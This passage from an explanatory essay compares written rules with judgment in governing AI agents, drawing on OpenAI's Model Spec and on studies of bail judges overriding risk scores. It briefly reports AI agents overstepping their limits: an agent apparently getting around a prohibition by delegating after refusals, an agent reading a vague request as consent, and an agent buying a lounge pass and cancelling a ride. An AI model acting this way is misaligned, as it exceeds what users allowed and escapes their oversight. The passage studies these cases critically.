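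The new text also limits that judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against two opposite failures. The first is following instructions only literally, which makes a model of little use in cases nobody foresaw, and the second is privately deciding what people "really" want, which replaces their judgment with the model's. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that the user might regret it, but it may not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. Auto mode's most common mistake, reading a vague request as consent, is an example of the second failure.

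Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The red lines are the same, including the one in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) against facilitating severe harms such as acts of violence. Two smaller changes matter for agents. The new Spec adds that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly, which one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees suspected an agent of doing after several refusals. But users can now override the principle on controlling side effects, which they could not do before. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

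Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models also combines firm boundaries with judgment. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. If that is right, the constitution leaves more for the model to work out, since whether an honest and considerate assistant would buy the pass is a broader question than whether the user asked for it.

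### Can anyone predict or check a model's judgment?

Much of the case for written rules comes from OpenAI, which argues in its March explanation that a public rule lets people tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or what the company intended. It says specific guidance also makes a model's answers to similar requests more consistent. OpenAI thinks a more intelligent model would still need such guidance, because intelligence doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. If a model were told only to be helpful and safe, it would make those choices itself, and the public would have nothing definite to dispute.

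Those are also the main objections to relying on a model's judgment. An engineer can read an access token's permissions and know that an agent can't reach the live database, but has to test a model to learn how it will judge a deletion. Even if the model handles 1,000 varied test cases without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. That estimate assumes the tests resemble the real work.

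Writing a prohibition into the Spec doesn't solve this problem, because the model still has to follow it. OpenAI concedes that training may lag behind the text, may accidentally teach the opposite and can't cover every situation. When OpenAI released the October revision, it said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), which cites Reuters. Like the PocketOS agent's instructions, a "hard rule" in the Spec therefore can't guarantee compliance, so a company that can't tolerate a single breach also needs a restriction outside the model.

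Defenders of judgment can reply that a predictable rule may be predictably wrong, like the $30 cap under which the agent buys the lounge pass and cancels the ride. People's judgment is also hard to predict, and Yan's participants approved what they had ruled out minutes earlier. After an accident, investigators can at least run the same case through a model a thousand times to see how often it errs, which they can't do with a tired engineer. But as in content moderation, a model that makes a mistake consistently will repeat it wherever the model runs.

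In many doubtful cases, good judgment under the new Spec means asking the user. According to Mowshowitz, a model that notices an opportunity the user might want should check before acting. For the lounge pass, the model would then make the same request that Yan's participants saw. Among participants who reviewed every action, 32 percent said yes to the pass, compared with 61 percent of the rule writers who were asked. Under OpenAI's principles, a purchase the user approves is the user's own decision, but Yan would count it as overreach.

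## Bail decisions: judges who can override a risk score

Bail decisions are easier to check than the lounge pass approvals in Yan's experiment, where nothing happened later to show whether an approval was a mistake. Many American courts give judges a risk score for each person arrested. The courts record the score, the judge's decision and, for people who are released, whether they returned to court and whether the police arrested them again. Researchers can use these records to test whether people who may override a fixed criterion improve on it. Armies, exchanges and platforms rarely have all of this information. In one large city, most judges made decisions worse by overriding the score, while in a Wisconsin county the score would have done worse than the judge.

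### How the score works

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the person goes home until the trial or stays in jail. The judge may also set bail, a sum the person must deposit to leave. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a mid-Atlantic city where the law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. The city's formula gives points for facts such as age, earlier arrests and pending charges. It converts the total points for new crime, at most 30, into a score from 1 to 6. The formula recommends detention for a score of 6 and release for any lower score, often with regular check-ins.

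The formula's designers wrote the criterion in advance and software applies it, but the judge makes the final decision and can override a recommendation to detain or release. Judges in this city overrode 54 percent of recommendations to detain and 12 percent of those to release. Hearings generally took less than five minutes, and judges usually decided beforehand from a short written report. The report contained facts that the formula ignored, such as whether the defendant was homeless and any concerns noted by a court officer.

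In bail decisions, a missed harm means releasing someone who then misses court or is arrested again, and a false alarm means detaining someone who would have done neither. Risk scores separate the two groups only moderately well. *Man and Machine*, a review of this research by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), cites results of 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A result of 0.7 means that if we pick at random one defendant who goes on to offend and one who doesn't, the first has the higher score about 70 percent of the time.

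### What a jailed defendant would have done

Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved after release. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because only the people whom judges selected for release have a recorded outcome, or label. We can't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, because the judge may have jailed them for a reason that isn't in the data, such as a threat against a witness.

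Researchers can get around the problem by using differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while another releases 80. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose behavior after release is on record, and remove the ten with the highest risk scores, as if they had been jailed under the formula. That leaves 80 releases out of 100 under the formula, the same as under the strict judge, from similar groups of defendants. If 12 of the formula's 80 miss court or get arrested, compared with 15 of the strict judge's 80, the formula chose better.

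Angelova and colleagues use the same differences to estimate what would happen if the formula released everyone below a given score. Suppose judges who release 80 percent of that group see misconduct in 14 percent of those released, and judges who release 90 percent see it in 16 percent. Extending the line to a release rate of 100 percent gives 18 percent. The researchers then compare each judge with the formula at the score cutoff that releases the same share of defendants:

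ΔM = M(judge) − M(formula)

M is the share of released defendants who miss court or get arrested again, so a positive ΔM means the judge did worse. The comparison requires equal release rates because otherwise a lenient judge could look careless just for releasing more people.

### Evidence in favor of the formula

The best-known comparison is a 2018 study of New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize. The researchers trained a model on past cases and simulated the results of letting it make the decisions. Crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, could have fallen by up to 24.7 percent without more people in jail, or the jail population could have fallen by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. These figures are upper limits from a simulation, and no court let the model make the decisions.

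New York judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent nearly as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. They put too much weight on the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offenses and treating low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the range of predicted risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest defendants. Even a model trained to imitate the judges outperformed them, probably because it copied their usual practice without their day-to-day inconsistency.

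Ashesh Rambachan later reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about judges' goals. He estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases where such mistakes occurred improved the results, but whether it should decide every case depended on how one weighed the harm of jailing people against the harm of crime.

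Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases decided between October 2016 and March 2020 by 62 judges who had a risk score in front of them. At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the formula alone. With about 31,400 defendants released, that amounts to roughly 750 more people who missed court or were arrested again. When they overrode the formula, about 90 percent of the judges did worse than it would have, and the other 10 percent, or about six judges, did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

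Some of the judges' apparent errors may come from money bail. Angelova and colleagues count defendants who can't pay as detained, so when a judge sets bail, detention depends partly on whether the defendant can pay. The judges who did worse than the formula were more likely to set money bail.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the formula about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the formula didn't have. The two groups of judges had similar political affiliations and years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

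The other judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, a weak predictor, and not enough to warning signs noted by the court officer, which predict more. They also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants. In a survey, they rated race as more important to their bail decisions than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay, and more often ordered treatment or counseling.

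Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are too imprecise to classify individual judges reliably. This makes it hard to let only the better judges override the formula and bind the rest to it with a hard limit. Judges in the study handled an average of 611 cases each and released about 507 people. With misconduct at about 16 percent, chance alone would typically move a judge's rate by 1.6 points in either direction, which is large compared with the average gap of 2.4 points. Even after more than three years, a court could easily put a good judge in the wrong group.

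### The trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score based on age, criminal history and the current charge. Judicial officers received the score in a random half of first hearings. A second formula turned the score into a recommendation for either cash bail or release without a deposit.

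Random assignment offers another solution to the selective-labels problem. The two halves should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released without bail. Suppose 620 of every 1,000 arrestees go home without bail and behave well when the judge has no score, but only 600 do when the judge has one. The judges with scores must then have imposed unnecessary bail on 20 more people, even though nobody can tell which 20. In symbols,

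FP₁ − FP₀ = TN₀ − TN₁

where FP is the share of unnecessary bail decisions, TN is the share of correct releases, and 1 and 0 stand for hearings with and without the score.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of those in the trial. They found that the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from 70 to about 76 percent.

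*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported similar final results. Among arrestees with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent went home without cash bail when the score was available and 58 percent when it wasn't. But across all cases, new criminal activity followed in 28 percent of those with the score and 27 percent of those without, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly.

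Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. Arrestees with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores, so judges learned little from the scores. They also estimate that the bail decision changed the behavior of only about 5 percent of arrestees. If so, even a much better score could not have reduced misconduct by much.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that making the recommendations binding would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, with no significant reduction in missed harms. This does not necessarily contradict the result from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate equal, whereas in Dane County the recommendations were for cash bail in 36 percent of cases and the judge alone imposed it in 25 percent. Some of the additional unnecessary bail therefore came from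 a stricter threshold, which the county could have changed, and not from a poorer ranking of defendants.

The result also depends on how much weight each error gets. For new violent crime, the judge did clearly better than the recommendations if an unnecessary cash bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as a missed harm. If a violent crime counts as more than about three times as bad as unnecessary bail, the data don't clearly favor either. No weighting the researchers tried made the recommendations clearly better than the judge.

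Llama 3, a language model from 2024, also imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge, but it received only the facts about each arrestee that went into the score, not the rest of the case. The result is also weak evidence about current models.

### When an override isn't a mistake

A judge who understands the risk may still override the score for another reason. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found evidence of this in Virginia, which introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s. Unlike the bail judges, sentencing judges may also consider how much punishment someone deserves.

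The scores did affect sentences. Stevenson and Doleac compared nonviolent offenders just above and below the cutoff for a recommendation to avoid jail or prison. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations and appeared to use the scores less over time. Incarceration showed no net change relative to offenders who weren't eligible for scoring, and there was no robust evidence of less reoffending.

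Much of the disagreement concerned young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so it raises the score, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. After judges began receiving the scores, the chance of incarceration for young offenders rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. A judge who rejects that trade-off has a different goal from the formula's designers, and we can't tell which goal is right by counting reoffenders.

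Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges are also reluctant to jail young people. If so, earlier studies overestimated how often judges misjudge risk. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they analyzed defendants by age, race and seriousness of the charge, so this reluctance probably doesn't explain most of the poor overrides in the city they studied.

Judges also have to consider who will be blamed. Several told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who wouldn't have. A low score may protect judges from some of that blame. Virginia's tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, yet average sentences fell after its introduction, perhaps because judges felt safer being lenient with people it rated low-risk. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommending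 leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases.

Political pressure can make judges less likely to override a recommendation to detain. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow these recommendations just before the vote, then went back to normal, while defendants' pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

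Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and they see no sign that judges rely on them too much. By contrast, the radiologists who accepted wrong ratings from a made-up AI did rely on it too much. A judge has more reason than a radiologist to form a separate view, because the law leaves the decision to the judge and the score covers only part of the case.

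### Formulas and experts since 1954

Psychologists compared formulas with experts long before courts adopted risk scores. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or reoffending. The formulas nearly always did as well or better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies in medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Experts did substantially better in only a small minority of the studies.

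One reason is consistency, since a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail cases from Harris County, Texas. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same decision 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. A few simple conditions, such as age and pending cases, reproduced at least 85 percent of the decisions of 17 of the 21 magistrates. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers first set aside decisions that no simple formula explained, and always predicting that a magistrate would refuse release without cash bail would be right in 82.5 percent of all cases. Still, it suggests that a magistrate may apply a personal, unwritten rule to most defendants and so repeat the same errors, as we expect a written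 rule to do. The study didn't include later outcomes, so it can't show whose rule was best.

Meehl also described when an expert should overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the movies on Friday, but we learn that he has just broken a leg, we should ignore the formula. The unexplained decisions in Harris County included such cases. In the sample that Manchanda and colleagues checked by hand, every decision involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail missing from the database. But people allowed to make exceptions tend to make too many. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city treated an out-of-state address as if it justified overruling the formula.

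### From defendants to commands

The bail studies give some reason to doubt that letting people override a fixed criterion for machines will improve decisions. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied made results worse when they overrode the formula, even though they were experienced, had information it lacked and could take minutes over a case. Someone approving an AI agent's commands every few seconds has less time and may have no information that the software lacks.

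However, bail suits a formula unusually well. Defendants can't erase their earlier arrests to get a lower score, whereas traders can sell before a known threshold is reached, and social media users can misspell a banned hashtag. The categories are also fairly stable, since a prior conviction means much the same from one year to the next, while an AI agent's tools can change within a week. Even so, the mid-Atlantic city updated its risk-scoring tool several times.

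Misconduct after release is also common enough to count. The average judge had 611 cases. If one command in 500 were harmful, a reviewer who checked 611 commands would see about one harmful command, far too few to tell a good reviewer from a bad one. A company would need to give each reviewer many more commands or plant fake harmful ones.

Companies could copy the courts' random assignment by sending similar commands to different reviewers and recording every override. Unlike courts, they can also run a refused command on a copy of the system to see what it would have done. That would work for deleting a database, but not for sending an email or a payment, where the harm depends on how someone else responds.
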